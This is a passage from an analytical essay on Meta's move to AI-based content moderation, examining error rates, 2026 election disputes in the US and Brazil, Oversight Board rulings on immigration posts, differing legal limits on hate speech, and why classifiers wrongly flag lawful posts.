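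It is also unclear which model the percentages describe. At the time of the June report, Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and had recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. In November, Meta gave the Guardian the same figures of 13% and 10% and attributed them to "the latest tests". The two models may have performed equally well, or Meta may have been repeating an earlier result.

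### When removals increase

Even a real improvement in accuracy can leave more people with wrongly deleted posts. The number of wrongful removals is

wrongful removals = total removals × share of removals that are wrong

so if the share falls by 13%, the number still rises once total removals grow by more than about 15% (1 / 0.87 ≈ 1.15). The table starts from reviewers who are wrong in 15% of removals, the middle of Meta's own estimate for December 2024.

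| | Total removals | Share wrong | Wrongful removals | Correct removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 100,000 | 15% | 15,000 | 85,000 |
| Models, same volume | 100,000 | 13.05% | 13,050 | 86,950 |
| Models, 15% more removals | 115,000 | 13.05% | 15,008 | 99,993 |
| Models, twice as many removals | 200,000 | 13.05% | 26,100 | 173,900 |

In the last row, the models wrongly remove 11,100 more posts than the reviewers did but correctly remove 88,900 more. People who worry mostly about hate will think this an excellent trade, though those whose posts about deportation policy are wrongly removed may disagree.

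It is uncertain whether AI models will increase the number of posts reviewed. A reviewer sees only the posts that reach a queue, but a model could read every post if it were cheap enough to run. To make no more wrongful removals than the reviewer in the invented example, a model that read all million posts could misjudge at most 0.2% of the innocent ones, a standard reviewers have never had to meet. However, Meta has required a higher level of confidence from its filters since January 2025 and has focused proactive enforcement on severe violations, so it may not want to use models to find more hate speech.

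Meta publishes one overall error figure. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people produce on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. For just 100 billion items, the upper limit would be 100 million wrongful removals, or over a million a day, though the true number may be far smaller. Nearly all of those items are things like holiday photos and birthday comments, which no sensible system would remove, so the figure is a poor guide to the risk for a harsh post on immigration. According to the same page, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025.

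In March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, YouTube sent many reviewers home and let software remove more videos without human review. The company later said it had to choose between removing too little and removing too much, and chose the latter. In areas such as violent extremism and child safety, it deliberately accepted lower accuracy, and removals more than tripled.

YouTube reported removing about 6.1 million videos in the first quarter of 2020 and 11.4 million in the second. Users appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters. Reinstatements after appeals rose from roughly 40,000 to 160,000 because removals nearly doubled and the share of appeals that succeeded rose from a quarter to about half. YouTube probably made more mistakes than it reversed, since many people never appeal. By September it was bringing reviewers back.

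YouTube's 2020 classifiers operated at thresholds the company had chosen in an emergency, and current language models are much better at reading context, so the episode is poor evidence about how accurate Meta's systems are now. It is better evidence about incentives, because a company that loses its reviewers has to choose between removing more lawful posts and missing more violations, and YouTube chose to remove more lawful videos.

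### What Meta's employees describe

Some Meta employees have less confidence in the models than the company's test results would suggest. One insider told the Financial Times in June that the models still removed harmless posts or quietly reduced their reach, and that oversight was too thin for such a fast rollout. The Guardian published further accounts from employees on November 25. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026), a summary of that story, quotes one employee calling the change "really a mess." The employee described trying to contact teams about a problem and finding that they no longer existed. Some surviving teams had lost half their people.

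The employees said the models struggled with nuance, especially outside English. If so, the promise to cover the languages of 98% of people online is more about where the systems run than how well they work there. A model with this weakness could still beat reviewers overall, because doing worse than them in a language with few test posts would have little effect on the average.

These are anonymous accounts from people whose colleagues have lost their jobs, and they contain no error rates. Perhaps most usefully, the employees said that users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected, even when they know someone at the company. Meta answered that users can appeal. Comparing only first decisions wouldn't show whether mistakes now last longer.

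bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) also reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the earlier pace. The rise could be due to more takedowns or to more people knowing where to report them. Platforms can also suspend accounts for reasons unrelated to any post.

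### The autumn elections

The same caution applies to the three election disputes from October 2026 that Wallace describes. They are often embarrassing for Meta, but few of the known errors came from a model misclassifying a post.

On October 17, Instagram suspended the account of the No Kings coalition, which organizes protests against the Trump administration, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. According to Bloomberg's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026), the company said the next day that a tool running on Anthropic's Claude had instead been the cause. The tool had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the normal rate, and a security system had mistaken this for bot traffic. An automated review caught the mistake about an hour later.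 The organizers said the explanation didn't make sense. If Meta's second explanation is right, the suspension had nothing to do with the content of their posts.

Ten days later, Instagram took down a page that Angie Nixon, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Florida, used to reach Latino voters. Her campaign was posting from a rally at the time. *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* (Carbonaro, 2026) quotes the notice, which refers to "account integrity", a rule about accounts and their activity. The page was back by early the next morning, and Meta blamed an error in its systems.

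Brazil's case is larger and less clear. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva was facing Flávio Bolsonaro in a runoff on October 25. In September, Meta briefly blocked Lula's campaign page from running ads, without specifying which rule the page had broken, and took down an Instagram profile a day after it published a viral video critical of Bolsonaro. Martins (2026) reports in *On Eve of Brazil Elections, Meta Content Moderation Decisions Raise Questions* that Meta reversed both decisions. On October 10, Lula's campaign complained to the Superior Electoral Court that Meta was favouring his opponent.

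Its complaints involved several unrelated systems. Automatic translation had changed "future prisoner" to "future president" in comments about Bolsonaro. Meta's image generator refused requests about Lula but accepted similar ones about Bolsonaro, which Meta attributed to a gap in its prompt filters. A fault had also distorted the view counts of some Instagram videos, and Meta said the problem was worldwide.

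The closest evidence of wrongful moderation comes from CTRL+Z, a Brazilian nonprofit. Its director writes in *Meta Moderation Failures Loom Over Brazil’s Runoff Presidential Election* (Dias, 2026) that the group collected over 1,100 reports of blocked accounts, restricted features and sudden falls in reach, more than 90% of them from Lula's supporters. Some activists said Meta had labelled their posts as terrorism-related or as child sexual abuse material. Those look like content errors. But people volunteered the reports during a heated campaign, so the reports can't show how often such errors happened or whether Lula's side suffered more of them. It is also unclear whether the new language models, an older classifier or a bad entry in a matching bank caused the apparent errors.

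| Incident | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|
| No Kings suspension | Security system that detects bots |
| Nixon's campaign page | Enforcement of account rules, trigger unclear |
| Block on Lula's campaign ads | Advertising enforcement, rule unspecified |
| "Future prisoner" as "future president" | Machine translation |
| Different treatment in the image generator | Prompt filters |
| Distorted view counts | Measurement fault |
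| Activists' posts labelled as terrorism or child abuse | Probably a content classifier or similar system |

On October 15, the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais, about $98,000, a day. Four days later, it found Meta's first answer insufficient and gave the company 24 hours to prove that it had restricted neither candidate. Meta's reply listed 17 measures. Savarese's *Meta tells Brazil's electoral court it treats Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro equally* (2026) describes one in which a person would check any automatic restriction on a presidential campaign's ad account within two hours. The court had required this measure, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Says It Adopted Court-Ordered Two-Hour Review for Brazil Campaign Ad Accounts* (2026).

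The promise is narrow, though opponents of automation could take it as an admission that important decisions need people. It guarantees a fast human review only after the software has acted, so a campaign could lose two hours of advertising before anyone noticed a mistake. It applies to the ad accounts of two campaigns, which a handful of staff could cover, and would not have helped an activist whose ordinary post Meta had labelled as terrorism. It also fits Meta's March plan, which reserved consequential decisions for people. The dispute is over whether an ordinary user's political post counts as consequential.

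Lula won with 51.8% of the valid votes. Brazil's electoral prosecutors told the court that Meta had not fully complied with its orders, and argued that technical faults could not easily explain errors that varied by candidate. Meta denied bias. Bolsonaro's campaign also complained of unfair treatment. By early November the court had not decided whether to fine the company.

### Other platforms

Other platforms are moving the same way as Meta. In an October 2026 report quoted by Wallace, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found that platforms increasingly rely on automated and crowdsourced systems instead of human oversight, and have disclosed little about how those systems work or are tested. ISD called depending on them during a fast-moving election "an untested proposition". The same description fits Meta's percentages, at least for anyone outside the company.

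Platforms are hard to compare because they count different things. YouTube reports whether software or a person first detected a video. Software detects most of them, but a reviewer may still have decided what to do. TikTok counts removals that its software carried out. In August 2025, while planning to cut moderation jobs in London, it said automation found and took down over 85% of the posts it removed for breaking its rules. Most of those posts may well have been easy cases, and the figure doesn't show how many of the removals were correct.

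X cut its staff before today's models were available to replace them. APC blames a surge in hate on X dismantling much of its trust and safety operation after Elon Musk's takeover in 2022. It cites Center for Countering Digital Hate research that found derogatory terms for gay men became 58% more common and those for transgender people 62% more common. These figures may overstate the increase, because word counts can't separate abuse from posts that quote it. Still, a platform can lose reviewers without gaining a system that does their work, so having fewer reviewers isn't reliable evidence of better automation.

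## The dispute over how much speech on immigration to allow

Better reviewers or models would not settle what the rules should forbid. Until January 2025, Meta's hate-speech policy forbade the claim that most migrants are thieves. The policy now allows it, so deleting a post for that sentence would have been correct under the policy in 2024 but an error a year later.

Whether a decision counts as a false positive or a false negative therefore depends on the rule. Suppose a system checks 1,000 posts, all angry about migrants. It removes 90 of the 100 in which the author calls migrants in general rapists, 150 of the 300 in which the author calls them thieves, and 30 of the 600 in which the author harshly demands tighter borders.

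| | Rule forbids both accusations | Rule forbids only the accusation of rape |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 400 | 100 |
| Correct removals | 240 | 90 |
| Wrongful removals (false positives) | 30 | 180 |
| Violating posts missed (false negatives) | 160 | 10 |
| Precision | 89% | 33% |
| Recall | 60% | 90% |

Both columns describe the same 270 removals. Supporters of the stricter rule see a system that misses 160 attacks on migrants, while supporters of the narrower rule see one that mostly deletes permitted opinions.

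### How far the law decides it

Platforms have a lot of freedom in choosing the rule, because democracies set very different legal limits on speech about migrants and minorities.

American law allows the most speech on immigration. In 1964 Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, invited a television crew to a rally in Ohio. He said there might have to be "revengeance" if the government kept suppressing white people, and called for sending Black people to Africa and Jews to Israel. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence. The US Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), holding that a state may punish people for advocating force or lawbreaking only if their speech is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. Under that test, a post demanding the expulsion of every migrant would almost always be legal. Facebook can still delete the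 post, because the First Amendment restrains only the government.

The European Court of Human Rights lets countries punish much more speech. Daniel Féret, chairman of Belgium's far-right National Front, campaigned with leaflets that opposed the "Islamification of Belgium" and called for sending non-European job-seekers home. A Belgian court sentenced him to 250 hours of community service and a suspended prison term, and barred him from elected office for ten years. In *Féret v. Belgium* (2009), the European court found by four votes to three that the conviction had not violated his freedom of expression. The majority held that insulting or ridiculing part of the population can amount to incitement to hatred, even without a call for violence or another crime. It also thought racist slogans did more harm during an election campaign.

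*Sanchez v. France* (2023) concerned a politician's liability for comments posted by other people. In 2011 Julien Sanchez, a National Front candidate for the French parliament, posted about a political rival on his public Facebook wall. Two other users added comments that linked Muslims in the city of Nîmes with drug dealing and prostitution. Sanchez asked people to be careful about what they wrote but didn't promptly delete the comments, and the French courts fined him. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights upheld the conviction by 13 votes to 4. The ruling gives cautious politicians a reason to delete comments that Facebook would leave up.

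Both European rulings allow countries to punish such speech but don't require them to. Propp (2025) points out in *Talking past each other*, an Atlantic Council analysis, that few other democracies share the American view. A platform with one worldwide rule will therefore either remove speech that is legal in Ohio or leave up speech that could be a crime in Belgium. Some platforms instead block a post only in the country where it is illegal.

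### What each side fears

People who want narrow rules often argue that immigration is a central issue in many elections, and that voters can't judge a party properly if a platform hides what it says on the subject. Joel Kaplan, Meta's policy chief, made a related argument for loosening the company's rules. The Star's *Campaigners fear spike in hate speech as Meta lifts restrictions* (2025) quotes him as objecting that people could say things "on TV or the floor of Congress" but not on Meta's platforms.

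People who want platforms to allow more speech on immigration may find a post disgusting and still distrust a private company that removes it shortly before a vote. Posts about migrants often combine a factual claim, a policy demand and an insult, so removing a post for the insult also removes the claim and the demand. Voters who think a platform suppresses their opinions may also stop trusting its other decisions, including justified removals of incitement. Hurried reviewers and imperfect software make many of their mistakes on borderline posts, and a broader rule makes more ordinary political argument borderline.

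People who want stricter rules worry about the migrants whom the posts attack. Many of these migrants cannot vote in elections where politicians argue about them, and the posts may lead to harm offline. In its 2025 decision on European migration posts, the Oversight Board cited experts on Polish vigilante groups that had organized "civic patrols" through social media. The patrols intimidated and attacked foreigners, and some of the attacks were on migrant accommodation. Polish police recorded 893 hate crimes in 2023, most often with racist or xenophobic motives. The Board also cited the 2024 riots in Britain as an example of how posts about race and immigration can contribute to violence.

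Loose rules can also reduce speech. A majority of the Board argued that if Meta allowed all hate speech short of incitement, migrants and other people who aren't white might withdraw from public debate. An audit of deleted posts would not count the posts those people decided not to write. Supporters of stricter rules consider missed attacks the larger error, and the finding that four-fifths of hateful tweets were still online after five months supports the view that platforms miss a lot. An appeal can restore a wrongly deleted post, but removing a threat doesn't undo it once the target has read it. When Meta changed its rules, Sarah Kate Ellis, president of the advocacy group GLAAD, warned that it was giving people a "green light" to target immigrants and others with violence and dehumanizing stories. OpenGlobalRights' *Zuckerberg's "updated" recipe for Meta* also argues that the changes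 violate the company's own human rights policy.

Much of the disagreement is over whether to judge a post alone or as one of thousands. One meme will rarely cause an attack, so moderators who apply a test of likely and imminent harm will nearly always leave it up. But if the harm accumulates, every hostile post contributes a little, and it is hard to say where removal should stop. The evidence on harm is also weak on causation. The Board's experts said anti-immigrant rhetoric in Germany "may have contributed" to attacks on immigrants and minorities. Hostile posts and attacks can rise together because the posts encourage violence, or because something else, such as a widely reported crime, provokes both.

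### Two posts before the 2024 European elections

The Oversight Board split over these arguments in April 2025, when it decided cases about a Polish post and a German post. Confederation, a Polish far-right alliance, had shared a meme on its official Facebook page in which Prime Minister Donald Tusk looks through a peephole while a Black man walks up behind him. The text calls the man a "murzyn" and connects him with the European Union's new migration pact. The caption urges people to vote for Confederation to stop "uncontrolled immigration". The post had about 170,000 views.

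The German post came from a page opposed to left-leaning groups and had about 9,000 views. It shows what appears to be an AI-generated picture of a blonde woman holding up her hand to say stop. The text blames the Green Party's immigration policy and says people should stop coming to Germany because it doesn't need any more "gang rape specialists". The post also includes, in smaller type, the address of an article on the German parliament's website about non-German suspects in gang rapes.

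Users reported both posts for hate speech, and Meta left them up. After the Oversight Board chose the cases, Meta's policy experts looked at the posts again and confirmed both decisions, according to the Board's *New Cases to Assess Content Sharing Critical Views of Immigration in Europe*. The experts read the rule the same way, so hasty reviewing can't explain the outcome.

Meta's Hateful Conduct policy sorts attacks on people into tiers. It protects migrants only from the most severe attacks, those in Tier 1, because Meta treats immigration status as a "quasi-protected characteristic". Tier 1 covers racial slurs and claims that a group consists of sexual predators or violent criminals. Calls to exclude a group are in Tier 2, so Meta allows "no more immigrants" but would remove a similar demand aimed at a race.

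The Board's majority accepted that Meta's rules would have allowed the Polish post without the word "murzyn". Meta had considered adding the word to its list of Polish slurs in 2023 but decided against it. The company said the word had historically been neutral and that its similarity to other words could lead to wrongful removals. The majority answered that the Polish Language Council had called the word archaic and pejorative in 2020, that the main dictionaries now mark it as offensive, and that it once also meant "slave". A minority thought Meta needed stronger evidence before banning an offensive word, because its policy defines slurs as words that "inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation".

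The German case depended on whether the post attacked more than half of a group, because Tier 1 applies only if it did. Under Meta's internal guidance, reviewers leave a post up if they can't tell, and Meta thought this one could refer to all, most or some migrants. The majority thought that calling the people entering the country "gang rape specialists", without a qualifier, clearly described immigrants in general. It recommended reversing the presumption, so that an ambiguous post would violate the rule unless its author clearly meant less than half of the group.

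| Claim | Meta's presumption | Majority's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Most immigrants are gang rapists | Remove | Remove |
| Immigrants are gang rapists | Leave up if the share is unclear | Remove |
| Some immigrants are gang rapists | Leave up | Leave up |

The minority found the German post deeply offensive but did not think it made a claim about all or most immigrants. The linked article discusses why immigrants may be over-represented in official statistics on gang rape, and the minority considered this a legitimate election topic. The minority also objected that the new presumption would make users explain themselves too much.

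The presumption determines which mistakes Meta makes when it can't be sure. Say 1,000 posts accuse "immigrants" of rape without giving a share, and 600 of the authors mean most or all of them. Meta's presumption misses 600 violations, while the majority's wrongly removes 400 posts. Reversing it would be worthwhile if one missed attack was more than two-thirds as bad as one wrongful removal. With a share p of authors who mean most or all, the condition is:

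p × harm of a missed attack > (1 − p) × harm of a wrongful removal

Neither the Board nor Meta estimated p. The majority could also object that readers may take a sentence as an attack on all immigrants, regardless of what its author meant.

The proposal may have mattered less than either side thought. Users could satisfy it by adding "some", which would be a small burden on honest users but would also let others evade the rule easily. It is also unclear which qualifiers would count. The majority gives "too many" as an example, yet "too many immigrants are rapists" doesn't specify less than half, as the formal recommendation would require.

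The Board then asked whether removal was compatible with human rights standards, which require restrictions on speech to be clear, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. It also uses the Rabat Plan of Action, a United Nations guide with six factors for judging whether speech amounts to incitement. The majority argued that Meta has to act quickly and with incomplete information, that removing a post differs from punishing its author, and that if the company waited until violence was imminent, it would be too late to prevent the violence. The majority also thought labels and reduced distribution would not adequately prevent the harm from many such posts.

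The minority thought this idea of cumulative harm was so loose that it no longer required a real causal link. The posts only asked people to vote or discuss immigration, and Meta had milder measures available. The minority also gave more weight to voters' access to a party's views in an election, while the majority thought the election increased the risk of violence and discrimination. The European court had taken the same view of campaigns as the majority in *Féret*, but that case concerned a criminal conviction.

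One of the majority's suggestions might appeal to both sides. Meta can warn users that a post may break a rule and let them change or delete it before any penalty. Confederation, for example, could have campaigned against the migration pact without the slur. In a 12-week test in 2023, users who received such notices deleted their post more than 20% of the time.

Meta had to remove the two posts because the Board's decisions on individual posts are binding, but it could reject the Board's recommendations. In Meta's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024), a page updated in June 2025, the company agreed to assess the Polish word under its usual process and to consult outside groups earlier when auditing its slur lists. It declined to reverse the presumption because that would probably restrict legitimate speech and could place "an undue expectation on users to explain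 their positions", which is close to the minority's wording. The guidance that had kept the German post up remained in force, so Meta might well leave up a similar accusation that was worded differently.

### Meta's changes of January 2025

Meta loosened its rules while the Board was considering the two cases. On January 7, 2025, Zuckerberg said the company would drop restrictions on speech about immigration and gender that were "out of touch with mainstream discourse". He argued that an effort to be more inclusive had increasingly served to silence people with different ideas. Fortune (2025) notes that he cited "recent elections" as a catalyst, and that the changes came as Meta prepared for the second Trump administration.

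Meta's main change for migrants was to move accusations of less serious crime from Tier 1 to Tier 2, where migrants have no protection, so a user may now write that most migrants are thieves, but still not that most are rapists. Meta also explained in a new passage that people sometimes use insulting language or call for exclusion when they discuss political topics such as immigration, and that its policies allow for this. Meta's leaked training materials list "Mexican immigrants are trash!" among the remarks that reviewers should now allow. That remark seems to add little to a debate about visas, but reviewers would make inconsistent decisions if they had to judge which insults contribute to a debate.

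Meta changed its enforcement at the same time. Its filters had previously scanned for violations of any rule. The company now planned to focus automated searches on illegal and high-severity violations and rely more on user reports for the rest. The new rule permits the accusation of theft however many users report it, but the change in enforcement means that some posts that are still forbidden may also stay online because nobody reported them.

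A group can want fewer wrongful removals without wanting looser rules. The EFF, the digital-rights group that favours human decisions, supported only part of Meta's package. It welcomed the company's admission that automated flagging had caused many mistakes, but criticized the new rules as selective, especially because they allowed more attacks on LGBTQ people. It also condemned policy changes aimed at enabling hatred of vulnerable groups.

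The Board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and hadn't published any prior assessment of their effects on human rights. It asked the company to identify the risks to immigrants, especially refugees and asylum seekers, and to report on them every six months. Meta replied that it had assessed the risks before January 7, taking into account safeguards such as user reports, and would study whether it could carry out the recommendation.

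In its first report after the change, Meta disclosed that it had removed far fewer Facebook posts for hateful conduct. Violent content and harassment became somewhat more common, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, but harassment falls under another policy, and Meta attributed its rise to a spike in March. A narrower rule and fewer automated searches would be expected to reduce hate-speech removals. The drop could mean more freedom for critics of immigration, more abuse of migrants, or both.

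In *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta reported that mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75% since the effort began. Like the halving it reported a quarter earlier, this drop may partly reflect a fall in removals. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is more informative. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was wrong. Meta had estimated one or two in ten for December 2024. That looks like an improvement, but the figures cover every kind of violation, and the rules changed between the two measurements.

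The rule change also affects prevalence, Meta's estimate of how often users see violating content. In the invented example at the start of this section, replacing the stricter rule with the narrower one cuts the number of violating posts from 400 to 100, although the posts themselves stay the same. Prevalence could therefore stay stable after January 2025 even if hostility towards migrants grew. A fair comparison would apply both versions of the policy to samples of posts from before and after the change.

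An outside test found serious gaps in enforcement. In January and February 2026, researchers from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that fights antisemitism, reported 253 accounts and posts on Instagram, according to Israel National News. Instagram removed 7% of them, or about 18. The test is relevant because the new approach relies more on user reports. However, the ADL chose material it considered hateful or extremist, much of it linked to white supremacists, so the result doesn't show how Instagram handles an ordinary angry post about asylum. There was also no equivalent test from before the change to compare it with.

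### "Cultural nationalism" in a British training course

Part of the dispute is about the terms governments use. In June 2025 the Daily Telegraph reported that official documents from Prevent, a British programme that tries to stop people from being drawn into terrorism, treated concern about mass migration as a "terrorist ideology". Teachers, health workers and other staff can refer people to the programme.

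The newspaper had quoted a real passage from an online refresher course. *Telegraph Blames Prevent for 2019 JTAC “Cultural Nationalism” Definition* (2025), a post on the blog Bartholomew's Notes, reproduces the text, which lists three common "sub categories of extreme right-wing terrorist ideologies". One is cultural nationalism, which the course describes as the belief that mass migration and the failure of some ethnic and cultural groups to integrate threaten Western culture, and many lawful political parties express similar views.

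The domestic intelligence agency MI5, counter-terrorism police and a joint analysis centre had already adopted the category in May 2019, so it was not Prevent's invention. The agencies used the categories to assess potential terrorists. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee published a longer definition in 2022, adding that there was "no suggestion that all those who hold these views" had terrorist intent. The course text at issue describes the belief without that caveat.

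Lord Young, general secretary of the British campaign group the Free Speech Union, asked the home secretary to reconsider. In his letter, quoted in the group's *Prevent deems concerns over migration ‘terrorist ideology’*, he warned that the definition "expands the scope of suspicion" to people with lawful but controversial views.

Before the dispute, the Home Office minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament that the official definition of extreme right-wing terrorism describes people who "use violence in furtherance of their ideology" (Jarvis, 2024, *Radicalism*). The course uses broader wording. It refers to "active or vocal support" for ideologies that advocate discrimination or violence, and vocal support can consist entirely of speech. When an MP asked in June 2025 how the department defined cultural nationalism, Jarvis didn't give a definition but pointed to guidance that the previous government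 had last revised in March 2024 (Jarvis, 2025, *Counter-terrorism*).

Another question was how many cultural nationalists had been referred to Prevent by staff since the start of 2024. In *Radicalism*, Hanson (2025) directed the questioner to the Home Office's regular figures by type of concern. In a February 2026 letter published by Beyond The Vote (2026), Jarvis said that people are eligible for Prevent support only if there is concern that they could be drawn into terrorism.

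The Telegraph's description therefore went too far if readers took it to mean the government regards everyone worried about migration as a potential terrorist. Lord Young's objection to the wording is stronger, because a teacher who read only that line might well refer a student for a lawful opinion. In September 2025 the Home Office issued guidance clarifying Prevent's thresholds, according to a UK parliamentary written answer. Specific advice on most ideologies is still missing, according to Rights and Security International's *RSI reveals that Prevent guidance on 'ideology' is missing*. The Home Office told the group in June 2026 that it had issued such advice only on incels and on people fascinated by extreme violence or mass-casualty attacks.

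### "We need to take back our country"

A dispute between American Republicans and the European Commission involves a hypothetical post. The House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025), a report by the Republican majority's staff, attacks the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. On May 7, 2025, the Commission held a closed workshop on the act for platforms, researchers and campaign groups. According to the committee, the Commission labelled the sentence "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech that platforms must censor. Politicians from Kamala Harris to Donald Trump have used much the same words.

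Racket News' *European Censorship Accelerates*, which strongly criticizes the EU, describes the workshop exercise in more detail. In it, a 16-year-old Muslim girl sees a post by a user called @Patriot90 that shows a woman in a hijab with the caption "Terrorist in disguise". The comments include the disputed sentence, and the girl feels anxious and afraid. According to MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group that also attacks the law, the exercise presents the sentence as "coded language to express anti-Muslim sentiment".

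The House Judiciary Democrats' *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)* adds that the user repeatedly sent the girl harassing messages. The Democrats accuse the Republicans of omitting the context that made the example hateful. The workshop papers support the Democrats on another point, since the ground rules said the Commission would not take positions on whether platforms were complying with the law. Participants were asked how a fictional platform could deal with coded language and memes, but also how it could assess false positives.

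The Republican claim that the Commission declared the sentence illegal is therefore misleading. But the exercise was careless, because it included a common political slogan in a session on illegal content without making clear whether the slogan, the caption or the harassment was illegal. A platform employee could have left thinking it was safest to remove all three.

The Commission has publicly defended the law in general terms. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen wrote to the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, that the act applies only within the EU and protects freedom of expression (LaPresse, 2025). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier has said that the act helped users overturn millions of unjustified removals (CADE, *Brussels rebukes US over claims of EU censorship*). In February 2026 the committee published a second report and alleged that the Commission had pressed platforms, in more than 100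 closed meetings since 2020, to change their worldwide rules (House Judiciary Committee, *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech*, 2026). The Commission called the findings "pure nonsense" (Euronews, 2026).

The Democrats also cite Commission figures showing that orders from authorities account for less than 0.001% of removals, while platforms make over 99% of moderation decisions on their own initiative to enforce their terms. This is good evidence that officials don't directly delete large numbers of posts. But the figures can't refute the committee's other argument, that platforms write stricter terms because they fear fines of up to 6% of worldwide revenue, because removals under such terms would count as the platforms' own decisions.

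A real German post is a better example for the committee than the workshop. In August 2024, a user on X replied "deport the whole lot of them" to an article about a Syrian family that had reportedly committed 110 offences. More than four months later, German authorities flagged the post to X as incitement to hatred and violence and an attack on human dignity. The user could have meant deporting the family for their reported offences or deporting Syrians in general for their nationality. The post is no longer accessible, and the committee couldn't establish why.

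## Why lawful posts on immigration are flagged as extremist

Posts on immigration are often short replies that lose much of their meaning when software scores them alone. For example, the comment "deport the whole lot of them" replied to an article about one family with 110 reported offences, but a classifier that received only the comment could not detect that context.

*HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found similar replies among the tweets that classifiers wrongly scored as most hateful. One read "illegal migrants, they say it themselves", and its writer may have been attacking migrants or repeating somebody else's words. Annotators labelled it neutral, but the researchers concede that many such replies may have been hateful in their original conversation, so some of these apparent false positives could be correct flags.

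Language models also flag harmless comments. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* that GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the comment "Yes you are." toxic when it appeared alone. They also tested GPT-4o, a later model, on comments that people had labelled harmless. About half of the comments it wrongly flagged contained no offensive term, so better handling of offensive terms would prevent at most about half of these errors.

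Platforms can reduce this problem by giving the model the article and the earlier replies, though the deportation post would still have been ambiguous.

### What HateDay measured

HateDay preceded the 2026 Twitter study and used 240,000 randomly chosen tweets from the same day, languages and countries. The models' average precision was 9.4% on these tweets, compared with 40% on existing academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck, a collection of short sentences written to test particular skills, such as recognizing a quotation.

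Part of that gap arises because the two datasets contain different shares of hateful text. A program that ranked posts at random would have an average precision equal to that share, which was about 0.7% in HateDay, while most HateCheck sentences are hateful. The 87.2% is therefore less impressive than it looks, and the 9.4% is roughly thirteen times better than chance, though still far too low for automatic removal.

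The models HateDay tested also date from 2024. It selected classifiers by their download counts in August of that year, and its two language models were small. The study is therefore poor evidence of how often a leading model would make mistakes now, but it is more useful for identifying the kinds of mistakes models make, because some newer models still make several of them.

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four models from Chinese developers on the 3,728 English sentences in HateCheck in September 2026. Each model's average of its accuracy on hateful sentences and its accuracy on harmless ones was between 95% and 97%, and the remaining mistakes were not random.

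### Insults and quotations

Many wrongly flagged posts are rude but not hateful. In HateDay, an average of almost a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each language or country were offensive but not hateful. Insults and hate speech share swear words and a hostile tone. Calling a mayor "human garbage" for opening or closing a refugee shelter, for example, is not an attack on a protected group.

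All four of the 2026 models misclassified the same 26 HateCheck sentences. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have shared about three. Of the 26, 24 were personal abuse or attacks on unprotected targets, including "You are human garbage." A platform that used a second model to check the first would probably miss many of these errors. Some posts like these may break harassment rules, so removing them can be right even when the hate-speech label is wrong.

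Lawful posts are also flagged because they quote hateful language. People who describe or condemn abuse often have to repeat it. A migrant might write, "My landlord said people like me are vermin," and a critic might quote a politician's racist remark in order to condemn it. HateDay's wrongly scored tweets included one that asked about somebody else's claim but still contained the hateful word: "was it the political scientist saying that Ukrainians are 'subhumans'?"

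HateCheck contains 173 sentences that quote hate in order to challenge it. One of the four models, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, flagged 27 of them, or about 16%. Its explanations described the words as a quotation, but it still counted them against the writer. The model also gave a confidence of at least 0.9 for 84% of its mistakes on HateCheck, so a platform that sent only low-confidence decisions to reviewers would miss most of these mistakes.

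Members of a minority may also use a slur about themselves. Another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 13 sentences about Black people, 8 of them because of such slurs. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven moderation models and found that they gave different results for the same content. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated slurs as harmful even in a sentence calling the group "great people", according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*. Others seemed to go by the overall sentiment. Whether flagging the sentence is an error depends on the platform's rule about slurs.

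### Shared words and hidden meanings

Mainstream politicians, government departments and extremists all write about borders, illegal entry and deportation. *The "Right" Discourse on Migration* (Chatterjee, Bajt and colleagues, 2025) studied 6,472 British and 11,761 French tweets about migration from right-wing and far-right sources. The French sources included the politician Éric Zemmour, and the third-largest British source was the Home Office. A classifier trained to treat every tweet in such a collection as far-right would learn to label official announcements far-right too.

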